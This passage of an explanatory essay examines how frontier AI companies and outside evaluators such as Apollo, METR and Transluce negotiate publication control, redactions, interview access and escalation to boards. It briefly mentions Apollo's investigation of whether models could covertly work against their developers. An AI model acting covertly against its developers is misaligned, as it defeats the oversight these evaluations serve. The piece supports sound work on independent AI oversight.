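The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about who controls publication. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

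The companies' concern about secrets is legitimate, since an evaluator could take valuable information to a competitor or expose it to thieves. For *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), the British security think tank RUSI worked with 39 experts to map the risks of different kinds of access. A rule that allows redactions for confidentiality will not prevent every dispute, because information about how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger.

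On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. METR can set its own priorities, but only within an agreed scope. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work.

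Apollo's terms with OpenAI show that disagreement between evaluators and staff may be hard to report. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

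If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that she considers a safeguard inadequate, Apollo can test the safeguard and publish the result. But the conversation may be the only evidence that an OpenAI expert disagreed with the company, in which case OpenAI could keep the disagreement out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limits the report's conclusions.

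OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, and Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its account of the restrictions draws largely on the evaluators' own announcements. A company that selects the interviewees can leave out dissenting employees without intending to.

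Some employees may be afraid to speak to outside evaluators. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who believe their former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

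Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

A company can give evaluators generous access and still ignore their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings barely influence decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating concerns. The evaluators similarly ask in their letter for prompt, unfiltered communication with company boards. With that access, an evaluator who disagrees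 with a planned release could tell the board before it happens, instead of explaining the disagreement in a report months later.
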